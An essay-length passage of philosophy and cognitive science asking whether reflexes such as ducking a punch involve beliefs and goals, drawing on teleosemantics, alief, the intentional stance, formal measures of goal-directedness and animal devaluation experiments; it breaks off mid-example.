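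Millikan says that pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive than beliefs or desires, rather than a combination of the two. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure goal only by combining it with facts, so both require a capacity for practical inference. An animal without this capacity can still use a state that varies with its surroundings and directly adjusts its behaviour to match.

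A reflex could contain a pushmi-pullyu state. Its descriptive content would be that something is about to hit the person's head, and its directive content would be to move the head away. This avoids the problem Rosa and Karim raised for the argument from the punch, because such a state needn't contain separate estimates of the probability of a blow and the harm it would do.

Millikan's theory also has to explain what gives the state its content. She starts from the idea of a proper function. A thing's proper function is roughly what earlier things of its type did that explains why the type still exists. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* describes how this idea applies to representations, which have a producer that makes them and a consumer that uses them. In ducking, the producer would be the part of the visual system that detects looming objects, and the consumer would be the part of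 the motor system that moves the head. The state's descriptive content is the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to do its job in the normal way. The directive content is what the consumer has the job of bringing about.

The content of the ducking reflex need not include "ducking will avoid the blow", even though ducking would have been useless if that were false. For Millikan, a descriptive representation adapts its user to the condition it represents. The reflex adapts people to the arrival of blows, since they tend to duck when a blow is coming and stay upright otherwise. It doesn't adapt them to whether ducking works, because they would duck either way.

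A representation of this sort can also be false most of the time. Millikan mentions the eyeblink reflex, which may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. The few useful blinks were enough to preserve the reflex. Similarly, the ducking reflex can have the content "a blow is coming" even if people usually duck when no blow is coming, because the content was true on the occasions that explain why people have the reflex.

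### Flies, pellets and fists

The best-known difficulty for Millikan's approach concerns a frog that catches flies with its tongue. Its visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies. The frog also snaps at a black pellet if an experimenter flicks one past it. If the state that makes it snap represents a fly, the state is false when the frog snaps at a pellet, but if it represents a small, dark, moving thing, it is true. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, says that every representation divides the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that wouldn't, so a theory of content should be able to determine which group the pellet case falls into.

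Selection history doesn't seem to settle whether a frog snaps at flies or at small dark moving things. The same snaps fed the frog's ancestors under either description, so Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't favour one description over the other.

Millikan looks at what the consumer needed. The frog's ancestors benefited from a snap because they caught food, and the food's darkness contributed nothing to the benefit, so the state represents food. Millikan (2001), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, also holds that even the most primitive representations are mostly of things in the environment, which would rule out the suggestion that the frog represents only a pattern on its retina. Other philosophers, such as Karen Neander, start from what the frog's visual system can pick out and conclude that it represents something small, dark and moving. Millikan can explain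 why snapping at a pellet is a mistake, but she has to say that the frog represents food even though its visual system can't tell food from a pellet.

The ducking reflex has the same problem. At least three contents fit its history, and they disagree about unusual cases.

| Possible content | A bare fist about to land | A well-padded glove about to land | A fist behind thick glass |
|---|---|---|---|
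| A shape is growing rapidly in front of me | True | True | True |
| Something is about to hit me | True | True | False |
| Something is about to injure me | True | False | False |

On Millikan's approach, the ducking reflex seems to represent impending injury, because harmless taps would have made no difference to anyone's survival. If so, people who duck away from a padded glove misrepresent it as harmful, even when it is about to hit them on the nose.

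The directive content is at least as hard to choose. Ducking lowered the head, which made the blow miss, which prevented an injury, and all of these effects helped preserve the reflex. We could choose the miss because it is the last effect the movement produces directly, but the reflex's history doesn't require us to stop there. It may be better to accept that the content is somewhat vague. A system that responds in one way to one kind of cue doesn't need to distinguish being hit from being injured, so we shouldn't expect to find that distinction in its states. This answer is reasonable for a reflex, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know which outcome the ducker was trying to bring about.

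Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states, the core claims of theories like Millikan's imply that every representation is one. Ordinary beliefs would then also be directive and ordinary desires also descriptive, so we could no longer use the idea to explain how reflexes differ from beliefs and desires. One could reply by keeping pushmi-pullyu representations and looking for another theory of content, since the hen's call seems to be both descriptive and directive whether or not its content comes from selection history.

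### Fear on the glass walkway

Gendler's aliefs also join a representation directly to a response, but usually include a feeling too. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, quotes her definition, which gives an alief representational (R), affective (A) and behavioural (B) content. A person has an alief when something activates a cluster of dispositions to have R-ish thoughts, feel A and do B. For the visitor on the glass walkway, R is the appearance of a cliff, A is fear and B is a routine for retreating. For the ducker, the three would be the appearance of an approaching fist, alarm and ducking.

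Nagel identifies two features that separate aliefs from beliefs. An alief's representation is not subject to a norm of accuracy in the way a belief is, and an alief can produce action without a desire. Both features fit the woman who flinches behind the glass, since she never accepted that the fist would reach her, and we don't have to suppose that she wanted to achieve anything by flinching.

But Nagel is not convinced that the parts belong together. On the walkway, the sight of the drop causes anxiety, and the anxiety makes the visitor hesitate. Describing these steps might explain the behaviour better than naming the whole bundle, although Gendler thinks both kinds of explanation are legitimate. Bundling the parts is even less natural when someone flinches from a punch, since the alarm may come after the head has moved.

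Another objection concerns animals, which may have only aliefs on Gendler's strict view of belief. A hungry animal and a full one can have the same information about hidden food and treat it very differently. Gendler could say that they have different aliefs, but then she would need many aliefs to explain what one belief and a changing desire could explain. If she says instead that desires strengthen or weaken an alief's effects, alief is no longer so independent of desire. This is a serious objection to alief as a general theory of animal behaviour, but it is less damaging for flinching, which seems to depend very little on what the person currently wants.

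Nagel also suggests that the walkway might reveal an unusually inflexible desire for self-preservation, one so strong that the mere appearance of danger sets it off. The bribed boxer makes this harder to accept, because he wants the punch to land and his head still jerks away. We could say that he also has a permanent desire not to be hit, but if nothing he learns or decides changes this desire, it's hard to see how it differs from the reflex.

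Gendler describes aliefs as unable to keep up with changes in the world, and Nagel objects partly on experimental grounds. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from four decks. Two of the decks pay well at first but lose money overall, and the other two pay less but come out ahead. Antoine Bechara and colleagues found that healthy participants began to favour the good decks, and to sweat slightly when about to draw from the bad ones, before they reported any feeling about which were which. Most couldn't explain their choices until about the eightieth card. Other researchers replied that the participants had known more in the early stages than the questions revealed, but they agreed that people don't need to consult such knowledge consciously to choose well. An automatic response can therefore sometimes follow the facts quite closely, so the fact that the flinch behind the glass is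 automatic doesn't explain why it persists.

Nagel's last example is fear of spiders. Peter de Jong and colleagues compared how strongly people with and without a spider phobia automatically associate spiders with bad things, and found no significant difference on several measures. If aliefs explained phobias, we would expect the association to be stronger in people with a phobia. They concluded that only the people without a phobia could override the association. Similarly, a trained boxer and a beginner may have the same alief when a fist approaches, in which case the alief can't explain why only the beginner ducks.

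### Does the content explain anything?

All these accounts offer some way to give a reflex content, but William Ramsey also demands an account of how a state's having content is relevant to what it does in the system (discussed in Ward, 2026, *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*). Reliably responding to something isn't enough, since the immune system reliably responds to infections but representing them isn't its job. Ramsey thinks that states which merely detect something are relay switches, and a looming detector wired directly to the neck muscles looks like one. We can trace how light reaching the eye leads to the movement without mentioning what any state represents. Ward notes that several philosophers think Ramsey dismisses detectors too quickly, and she doesn't take a side.

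She does extend his demand to states that direct behaviour. A nerve cell firing in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract, but the firing doesn't represent the command to contract, because it can cause the contraction in only one way. On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. It must also contribute specifically to that outcome, unlike the states that keep a person balanced while throwing a ball. For instance, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex can represent grasping if it leads to different finger movements depending on the object and the hand's starting position.

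A person who ducks under a hook and leans back from an uppercut may not meet this standard. Each kind of punch might trigger its own fixed movement through its own state, and then none of the states would be flexible. A better test would be to throw the same punch at her when she is standing in the open, crouching, and leaning against the ropes. If the same internal state moves her head out of the way with a different movement each time, it is useful to say that the state represents getting clear of the fist. Ward admits that it's hard to say how different two behaviours have to be, since even a heart's change from 80 to 90 beats per minute could count as a difference, but a step back and a twist of the neck are clearly different enough.

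A fixed ducking reflex doesn't meet Ramsey's demand, and most of the accounts don't change that. Dennett's account doesn't require any particular state in the ducker to have the content, so it leaves the demand unanswered. The rule in Cummins's account explains her movement, but only because her nervous system executes it, and she doesn't represent it. Saying that she ducked because of an alief explains little unless we separate the alief's parts, because anyone with the relevant alief has, by definition, an active disposition to duck.

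The common cause that Evans and Davies require could help show that the five defensive responses involve a belief or goal, but only if the responses it produces vary with the situation. A shared state that triggers all five every time still works like a relay switch. If the state made the boxer step back when she had room and raise an arm when she was against the ropes, there would be a much stronger case that it represents an outcome.

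Millikan's account is the most promising for a simple reflex, but selection history can't be what moves the ducker's head. Suppose a mutation gives one child the first ducking reflex. On Millikan's account, the state behind it has no selection history and so no content yet, although the child's head moves exactly as her great-grandchildren's heads will. A defender could say that the content explains why ducking succeeds. A great-grandchild's state is true when she avoids a punch and false when she ducks from a shadow, which gains her nothing. But the content adds only a little to the explanation, because the approaching fist would explain the success equally well if nothing in her represented it.

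## If a reflex has goals, does everything have goals?

The argument from the punch also applies to a thermostat. A rule that turns on the heating below 18 degrees is useful only if a low reading means the room is cold, the heating warms it, and somebody minds the cold. Manufacturers build thermostats because these things are true. If the ducker has two beliefs and a goal, then by the same reasoning a thermostat believes that the room is cold and that heating will help, and it wants the room to be warm. A heart would have similar attitudes, since hearts exist because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive.

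Rivers don't exist because of any benefit from reaching the sea, so the second step of the argument fails for them. But as-if attribution fits them quite well, since a river's water moves as if it wanted to reach the sea and knew that the way there was downhill. If fitting this description were enough for having a goal, rivers would have goals, and it's hard to think of anything that wouldn't, so we would learn nothing about a reflex from being told that it has one.

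### Predicting with beliefs and desires

Dennett's answer is that a system has beliefs and desires only if treating it as a rational agent helps us predict what it will do. He calls this treatment the intentional stance, and McGregor and Chrisley (2020) quote his instructions for it in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*. We work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. To take what he calls the physical stance, we instead predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

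We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to. But we can predict this at least as well from physics, so supposing that the lectern has a desire doesn't help us. People are different, because we can't predict much of what they do from physics.

This answer seems to make belief relative to the observer. Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict people's movements from physics alone, without attributing beliefs to them. The Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, ask the caller whether he is bringing the boss to dinner, and tell him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within an hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and can't understand how the Earthling did it with so little information. Dennett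 concludes that the Martian is missing a pattern that only talk of beliefs and desires can explain.

McGregor and Chrisley reply that the Martian would be just as amazed by a prediction about a falling rock. An Earthling who sees a rock start to roll down a rugged slope with nothing in its way can predict at once that it will cross a line painted halfway down. The Martian could only calculate the rock's path bounce by bounce. This is a good objection because it shows that a shortcut can reveal a real pattern without revealing a belief.

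Dennett's comparison with physics still helps with reflexes. "She moves her head when something looms" predicts the ducking at least as well as "she wants not to be hit", and it also predicts that she will flinch when she is behind glass. By this standard, a bare ducking reflex is in the same category as the lectern, but the person who has it is not, since we need her beliefs and desires to predict almost everything else she does.

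### A blob that goes to the wrong place

McGregor and Chrisley try to show that a scientist with no notion of beliefs or goals would still have reason to invent similar concepts. In their thought experiment, a machine releases a ball at the top of a rugged surface, and within five seconds the ball drops out of one of two chutes, 10 cm apart. A blob starts each trial at a fixed place on the floor. In over 90 per cent of trials, it reaches the spot directly under the chute the ball falls from, also within five seconds. The scientist knows where the blob starts and finishes and how fast it can move, but not what moves it.

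Suppose the blob's top speed is 2 cm per second and she wants to know where it will be after three seconds. If the trial goes as usual, it will then have two seconds left, so it can be at most 4 cm from the chute where it ends up. The midpoint is 5 cm from each chute, so the blob must be on the ball's side by then. She has worked out an earlier event partly from a later one, which McGregor and Chrisley call temporal interpolation.

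The method also works when the later event is uncertain. Suppose half the release settings should send the ball left, the settings predict the ball's chute 99 per cent of the time, and the blob finishes under the ball in 90 per cent of trials. Out of 100 trials, 50 have settings that should send the ball left. In those 50, the blob misses the ball at most 10 times, and the ball goes the other way at most once. If the blob can only finish on the side it sets off towards, it must set off left in at least 39 of the 50 trials, or 78 per cent.

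She could instead list every release setting and where the blob went. But tiny changes in the release alter the ball's path, so the settings that send the ball left form an arbitrary-looking list of numbers. "The blob ends up where the ball falls" is much shorter than that list. If the ball always fell on whichever side the machine released it towards, the scientist could predict where the blob would go from the direction of release, without mentioning where the ball ends up.

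So far the blob has something like a goal, but nothing like a belief. In the second version of the experiment, the surface is inside a lead-lined box in a vacuum chamber. Once the box is closed, the scientist switches on a magnetic field inside it that diverts the ball to the other chute. Nothing in the box can now affect the blob, so she predicts it will go where the ball would have fallen without the magnet. She needs two ideas to make this prediction: the outcome the blob usually brings about, and an imaginary situation in which its movements would bring about that outcome. McGregor and Chrisley compare the outcome to a goal and the imaginary situation to a false belief.

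Their conditions seem to cover rivers too. Suppose a hiker knows only where a stream rises and where it reaches the sea, and uses this to guess which valleys it flows through. Workers dammed the stream near its mouth this morning. The dam can't yet affect the water near the spring, so that water flows as it would without a dam. By the same reasoning, the water behaves as if it falsely believed there was no dam and wanted to reach the sea.

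McGregor and Chrisley could accept this, since they deliberately take no position on whether their terms describe beliefs or goals in the system itself. But then we can't use their argument to decide whether a reflex has beliefs or goals. Oddly, there is less reason to attribute a goal to the ducking reflex than to the blob. We can easily describe what triggers the reflex, so we have little reason to predict the movement from its outcome.

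### A utility function for any behaviour

Decision theory can give anything a goal, even without a pattern of outcomes for the goal to explain. Take any deterministic policy π, and let h be a complete history of what the agent observes and does. We can define a utility function U as follows:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π picks at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π always produces a history with utility 1, and no history has a higher utility. The agent therefore maximises its expected utility, whatever probabilities it assigns to events. Any policy that has some chance of departing from π does worse.

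Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, uses a version of this construction in which the agent gets one unit of utility each time it acts as π does. His best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. It perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards twitching, but few people would say that it has a goal. The same construction works for an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". It also works for a person who flinches behind glass, if we give a utility of 1 to lives in which she ducks at every looming shape. This function doesn't depend on whether she is hit, so maximising it can't show that she has the goal of avoiding punches.

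Shah criticises a family of arguments about highly capable AI systems. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a forum essay that also disputes these arguments, summarises them as follows. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. A sufficiently advanced agent wouldn't do that, so it must be representable as an expected utility maximiser. People often infer that it will probably also pursue goals.

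To see where the last inference goes wrong, suppose someone pays a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea. She ends up with tea again, three pence poorer. If she cares only about drinks and money, no utility function fits her choices, because coffee would have to be worth more to her than tea, cocoa more than coffee, and tea more than cocoa. But perhaps she also cares about how she got her drink, and prefers getting tea back after three swaps to keeping it all along. Her choices then maximise a utility function, because she values making the swaps more than the three pence.

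The construction shows that we learn nothing about an agent's behaviour if we know only that it maximises some function of complete histories. So coherence arguments can't, by themselves, establish that an agent has goals. We could learn something if we also knew that the agent cares about a limited range of outcomes, such as drinks and money, but we would need another reason to believe this. Shah accepts that there may be such reasons. He agrees that people are unlikely to build an intelligent system that merely twitches. He also expects that a system which explicitly represents its utility function and maximises it would usually behave as if it had a goal, because a function that it can write down must be fairly simple.

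Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not ones an observer invents to fit its behaviour. This seems right for an agent that has preferences. A person who wants to save money but pays for a series of swaps that leaves her with what she started with is making a mistake, even if someone else can invent a preference that would make her choices coherent. But we can't apply Grace's point to a reflex until we decide whether it has any preferences.

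*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, returns to Dennett. It grants that every object perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the object actually causes, but argues that if modelling something as maximising expected utility is a good idea for you, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you. Modelling the twitching robot this way isn't useful, because we can't write down its utility function without first knowing what the robot does in every situation, which leaves nothing to predict.

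### Agents and devices

Whether a goal is worth attributing therefore depends on the alternative explanations. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this comparison precise. A "device" is a system described by how its inputs lead to its outputs, and an "agent" is a system described by what its actions optimise. Anything can fit either description, but one may be much simpler. A falling stone is better described by physics than by a goal of reaching the ground, because the goal alone doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well without searching ahead. We could describe the network by its huge list of numerical weights, but "it wants to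 win at Go" is far shorter.

Orseau and colleagues start by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. They then use Bayes' rule to update on what the system does:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

M_agent is the average probability of the observed actions across a set of possible goals, weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand. M_device is the corresponding average across a set of input-output rules. Real agents make mistakes, so the probabilities for each goal are based on a system that usually, but not always, takes one of the best actions for reaching it.

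They tested the method on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device could react only to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move. When an object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by over a hundred million to one. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by over 900 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the object took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route was 36. Even this inefficient route was evidence of a goal, because an object following simple reactions was unlikely to reach the balloon at all.

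### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score behaviour by how much better a goal predicts it than random guessing would. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For each level of success that an agent could have, they find the most random policy with that level of success, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single choice in situation s, this policy has the form

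π_β(a | s) = exp(β × E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | a′, s]),

where E[U | a, s] is the expected utility of action a, and the sum covers every available action a′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the predicted agent chooses at random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more often. If there are n actions, the score of a policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)].

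If we don't know what the agent might be aiming at, we take the highest score across a set of utility functions. When the agent makes a series of choices, MacDermott and colleagues add up the scores for each choice. Their predicted agent takes its later choices into account when making earlier ones.

In their simplest example, a mouse goes left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, using natural logarithms. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two actions.

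### Two robots and a mirror

We can apply the two methods to a reflex in a similar example. Two robots are tested on a row of three squares. In each trial, one robot starts on the middle square, with cheese at one end, and has one move. In half of the trials, a mirror makes the cheese appear at the wrong end. The reflex robot moves towards the end where its camera shows cheese. Scott Alexander's blue-minimizing robot, which fires at anything its camera registers as blue, works on the same principle. The planning robot can recognise the mirror, so it works out where the cheese is and goes there.

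Suppose we watch each robot for 20 trials, with the cheese equally often at each end and mirrors in half of the trials at each end. A simplified version of Orseau and colleagues' method needs only one formula. If a rule recommends one of two actions in each of n trials, and the robot follows the recommendation k times, the probability of its choices, averaged over every possible error rate, is

k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!.

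We apply this once to all 20 trials for the goal of getting the cheese. For a device that reacts to where the cheese appears, we apply it to each of the two cues separately and multiply the results.

The reflex robot gets the cheese in 10 trials out of 20. Under the goal explanation, its choices have a probability of 10! × 10! / 21!, or about one in 3.9 million. Under the device explanation, the probability is 1/11 for each cue and 1/121 overall, which is about 32,000 times higher. The planning robot always gets the cheese, so its choices have a probability of 1/21 under the goal explanation. For each cue, it goes left five times and right five times, so the probability under the device explanation is about one in 7.7 million.

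The reflex robot succeeds half the time, which is no better than chance, so its MEG score for the goal of getting the cheese is zero. The planning robot scores 0.69. The table compares these scores with those we would get without mirrors, and with an extra goal.

| Trials | Goals we consider | Reflex robot: P(agent) | Planning robot: P(agent) | Reflex robot: MEG | Planning robot: MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
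| No mirrors | Get the cheese | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mirrors in half the trials | Get the cheese | 0.00003 | Over 0.9999 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Mirrors in half the trials | Get the cheese, or reach the end where it appears | 0.74 | Over 0.9999 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Without mirrors, both robots score well because they behave identically. The agent explanation even has a slight advantage, because it needs only one goal to cover both ends of the row, while the device explanation needs a separate rule for each.

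The choice of device rules also affects the result. If a device can react to the mirror as well as to the apparent cheese, four rules describe the planning robot perfectly, and each gives its five trials a probability of 1/6. The odds then favour the agent explanation by only about 62 to one. A third robot that actually ran on those four rules, without working anything out, would get the same score. Neither method can distinguish a represented goal from a table of responses that produces the same policy.

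Orseau and colleagues discuss a more general version of this problem. If we allow every possible program as a device and penalise programs only for their length, a device could contain a planner, so the agent explanation could never beat the device explanation by more than the penalty for describing the planner. They suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute their actions. They call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and on which descriptions the observer finds easy to use.

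### Which goals should we allow?

In the last row of the table, the reflex robot becomes a probable agent because we allowed the goal of reaching the end where the cheese appears. Orseau and colleagues' results depend on a similar choice. They classified an object that turned whenever it faced a wall as a device, but avoiding walls wasn't one of their four possible goals. In another trial, the object headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device explanation was much more probable if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but much less probable if agents could switch goals.

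MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that with a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own actions. This is the extreme form of the problem, as in the triviality construction. They avoid it by choosing target variables that don't include the system's actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. But if the target variables leave out the outcome an agent is pursuing, its score may be too low. They therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than as evidence that there is none.

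The set of goals also affects how impressive a success looks. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares next to a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. As the target area grew from one square to four, a perfect agent's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have succeeded. The score stayed higher when the method could search for the best-fitting goal, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted this better. Similarly, "stay alive" is a poor explanation of why someone ducks, since a person can survive an ordinary day while moving her head in almost any way.

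MEG is only limited help in telling whether a ducker is trying to make the fist miss or to avoid injury. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choice is related to a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. So if ducking is related to injury only through whether the fist lands, the score for making the fist miss can't be lower than the score for avoiding injury. That doesn't show that the person wants the miss for its own sake, because someone who cares only about avoiding injury would have the same reason to make the fist miss.

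A further difficulty is that an agent can have a goal and fail to reach it. *Goal-directedness* (2022), another forum essay, gives the example of a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water. "It wants to be in the trap" predicts the wasp's behaviour better than "it wants sugar", but wasps presumably don't want to be in traps. The essay proposes including limits on the agent's knowledge and reasoning in the explanation, so we could say that the wasp wants sugar and doesn't understand the trap. This is clearly a better description, but it gives us more freedom to invent goals. We could also say that the twitching robot wants to save the world and falsely believes that twitching will do it. The essay counts these limits and false beliefs towards an explanation's complexity, so an explanation that includes an elaborate delusion would have to predict enough to justify the added complexity.

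### How many of the trials have mirrors?

The choice of situations can change a score even if we keep the same goals and the robot never changes. Let g be the fraction of trials with mirrors. The reflex robot gets the cheese in a fraction 1 − g of trials, and its MEG score for getting the cheese is

log 2 + g × log g + (1 − g) × log(1 − g).

The score is 0.69 with no mirrors. With mirrors in a fifth of trials, it is 0.19, the same as for the mouse that goes the right way 80 per cent of the time. It falls to zero when half the trials have mirrors, but returns to 0.69 when every trial has one, because the robot then misses the cheese every time and MEG gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when an agent does worse than chance, but they don't do so.

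They also point out that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores. If the policies differ only in their first move, that move may lead the agents into different parts of the environment, where they face different choices. A score therefore describes a policy only in the situations we used to measure it. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard object to measures of this kind more generally.

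For someone who ducks, glass panes and feints serve the same purpose as the mirrors. If we only observe ordinary fights, someone who ducks purely by reflex and someone who ducks only to avoid being hit may get the same score for the goal of avoiding punches.

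## What behaviour shows that an action depends on a goal?

Scott Alexander's 2011 essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot with a camera and a laser. The robot moves forward, sweeps the camera across the scene, and fires at any part of the image that contains enough blue. Alexander points out that anyone watching would conclude that its goal was to rid the world of blue objects. He then puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The way to reduce the amount of blue is to destroy the projector, but the robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, to no effect. If it comes back to the room, it does the same again.

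Next, someone fits the camera with a lens that makes blue objects look yellow and yellow objects look blue. A robot with the goal of reducing blue would try to prevent this, or would start firing at whatever looked yellow. Alexander's robot does neither, and shoots yellow objects because they now look blue to its camera.

Like the mirrors in the cheese trials, the hologram and the lens create situations where following the rule and pursuing the goal require different actions.

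Alexander also gives the robot a separate module with human-level intelligence and teaches it how hologram projectors work. The robot still fires at the hologram, because the program that controls the laser hasn't changed. The robot as a whole contains the information that the shot is useless, but its firing doesn't depend on that information. Similarly, someone may flinch behind thick glass even though they know it will protect them.

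A system can fail a test like this and still have a goal. In a reply to the essay, Wei Dai imagines a robot that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. It prefers fewer blue cells and predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour. The robot represents a goal and chooses its shots by what it expects them to achieve, but it also fires at holograms, because it always wrongly predicts that shooting them will change their colour. So an experimenter has to check that an animal has noticed what changed before concluding that it has no goal.

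### Food that makes a rat ill

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects food and wants it. Or the food it got earlier may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, in which case the rat needn't expect anything. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) described experiments that could distinguish these explanations.

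Researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. After training, they repeatedly let some of the rats eat the first food and then injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill, until these rats ate much less of it. The other rats did not become ill after eating that food. When both groups had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food, the rats with the aversion pressed less.

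Leaving out the food during the test is the most important part of the design. If pressing had still produced food, the rats could have learned at the lever that something unpleasant now followed a press. That would have weakened the link between lever and movement even if the rats had no expectation about the food. With no food, both groups had the same experience at the lever. Pressing had never given the rats with the aversion food they disliked, so they seem to have combined two things they learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad.

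Illness alone might make a rat sluggish or put it off food in general, so a second food is useful in such experiments. An experimenter can make every rat equally ill and vary only which food came before the illness. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes another common method, in which an animal learns to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another. Before the test, the animal eats as much as it likes of one reward. If it then mostly avoids the action that used to earn that reward, general fullness can't be the explanation.

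Testing without food also requires the rat to remember what the food is worth. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports experiments on rats with damage to a part of the cortex involved in taste. These rats learned to press levers and pull chains as well as other rats did. When they were tested without food, having just eaten their fill of one food affected their choice of action less than it did in other rats. They could still adjust their choice when they could taste the food during the test.

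Even healthy rats have to learn what a food is worth to them in a new state. Rats that learned to press for pellets while hungry press less when tested without hunger only if they have already eaten the pellets when not hungry. This helps the case for a goal, since losing their hunger doesn't reduce the pressing directly, and the pressing depends on what they have learned about the pellets. But a rat can also keep pressing for food because it hasn't yet learned that it would no longer enjoy it, much as Wei Dai's robot keeps firing because it doesn't know that the shots are useless.

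Psychologists usually classify an action as a habit if it continues after the animal has stopped wanting the outcome, and they expect long training to produce habits. *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that demonstrating a habit isn't straightforward, partly because the experimenter may not have made the outcome bad enough.

In an example from *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, smoking a cigarette before a test reduced smokers' craving and the amount they worked for more cigarettes. It didn't reduce the extra effort prompted by a cue, which looks like a habit. But the smokers still worked for cigarettes at a rate above 40 per cent whatever the cue, and regular smokers know that a craving soon comes back, so they may have had the goal of collecting cigarettes to smoke later.

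### Changing what the action does

A rat might also stop pressing after devaluation for another reason. The lever may remind it of the food, and that reminder may now make it queasy enough to keep away. The rat would then connect the lever with the food, but it wouldn't have to expect pressing to produce anything. To rule this out, we need to change what pressing does while keeping the food as attractive as before.

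Psychologists therefore use two criteria, which *Hierarchical Action Control* sets out. An action is goal-directed if it is sensitive both to changes in its causal connection with the outcome (often called the belief criterion) and to changes in the outcome's value (the desire criterion). Someone who presses a lift button meets both if she would stop on learning that the lift was broken, and would also stop on deciding to stay where she was. The flinch behind glass fails the belief criterion, and the bribed boxer's reflex fails the desire criterion.

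To test the belief criterion, experimenters give the animal free rewards. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of how strongly an action A affects an outcome O:

ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A).

Suppose food follows a rat's press within ten seconds with probability 0.4 and never comes otherwise. ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is then 0.4. If the experimenter also delivers food after 40 per cent of the ten-second periods without a press, ΔP falls to zero and pressing no longer makes food more likely. Animals trained in this way press less, even though food still follows a press as often as it did before. If rewards merely strengthened pressing, there would be no obvious reason for this decline.

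Free food might also reduce pressing by filling the animal up or luring it to the food tray. *Controlling one's world* describes a marmoset experiment that controls for this. The marmosets learned two actions, each of which earned a different juice. In some sessions they also got free juice of the kind they were working for, and in others they got the other kind. Only free juice of the same kind made the action pointless, and the marmosets responded less when they got it.

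People can know that an action is pointless and still do it. The title of the paper on obsessive-compulsive disorder indicates that, after this kind of change, behaviour may not reflect what people know about an action's effects. So asking people what they expect from an action can't replace testing whether the action depends on that expectation.

### Would the agent act differently if its actions did something else?

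*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a similar idea into a general definition. An agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it blocks the pipe only by accident.

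Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and it ends up on the side it chose with probability p and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and if it chooses left, its chance is (1 − p)q + p(1 − q). Subtracting the second expression from the first gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1). So the mouse should go right when p and q are both above a half, and also when both are below a half. Kenton and colleagues start with p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, and the table adds three possible changes.

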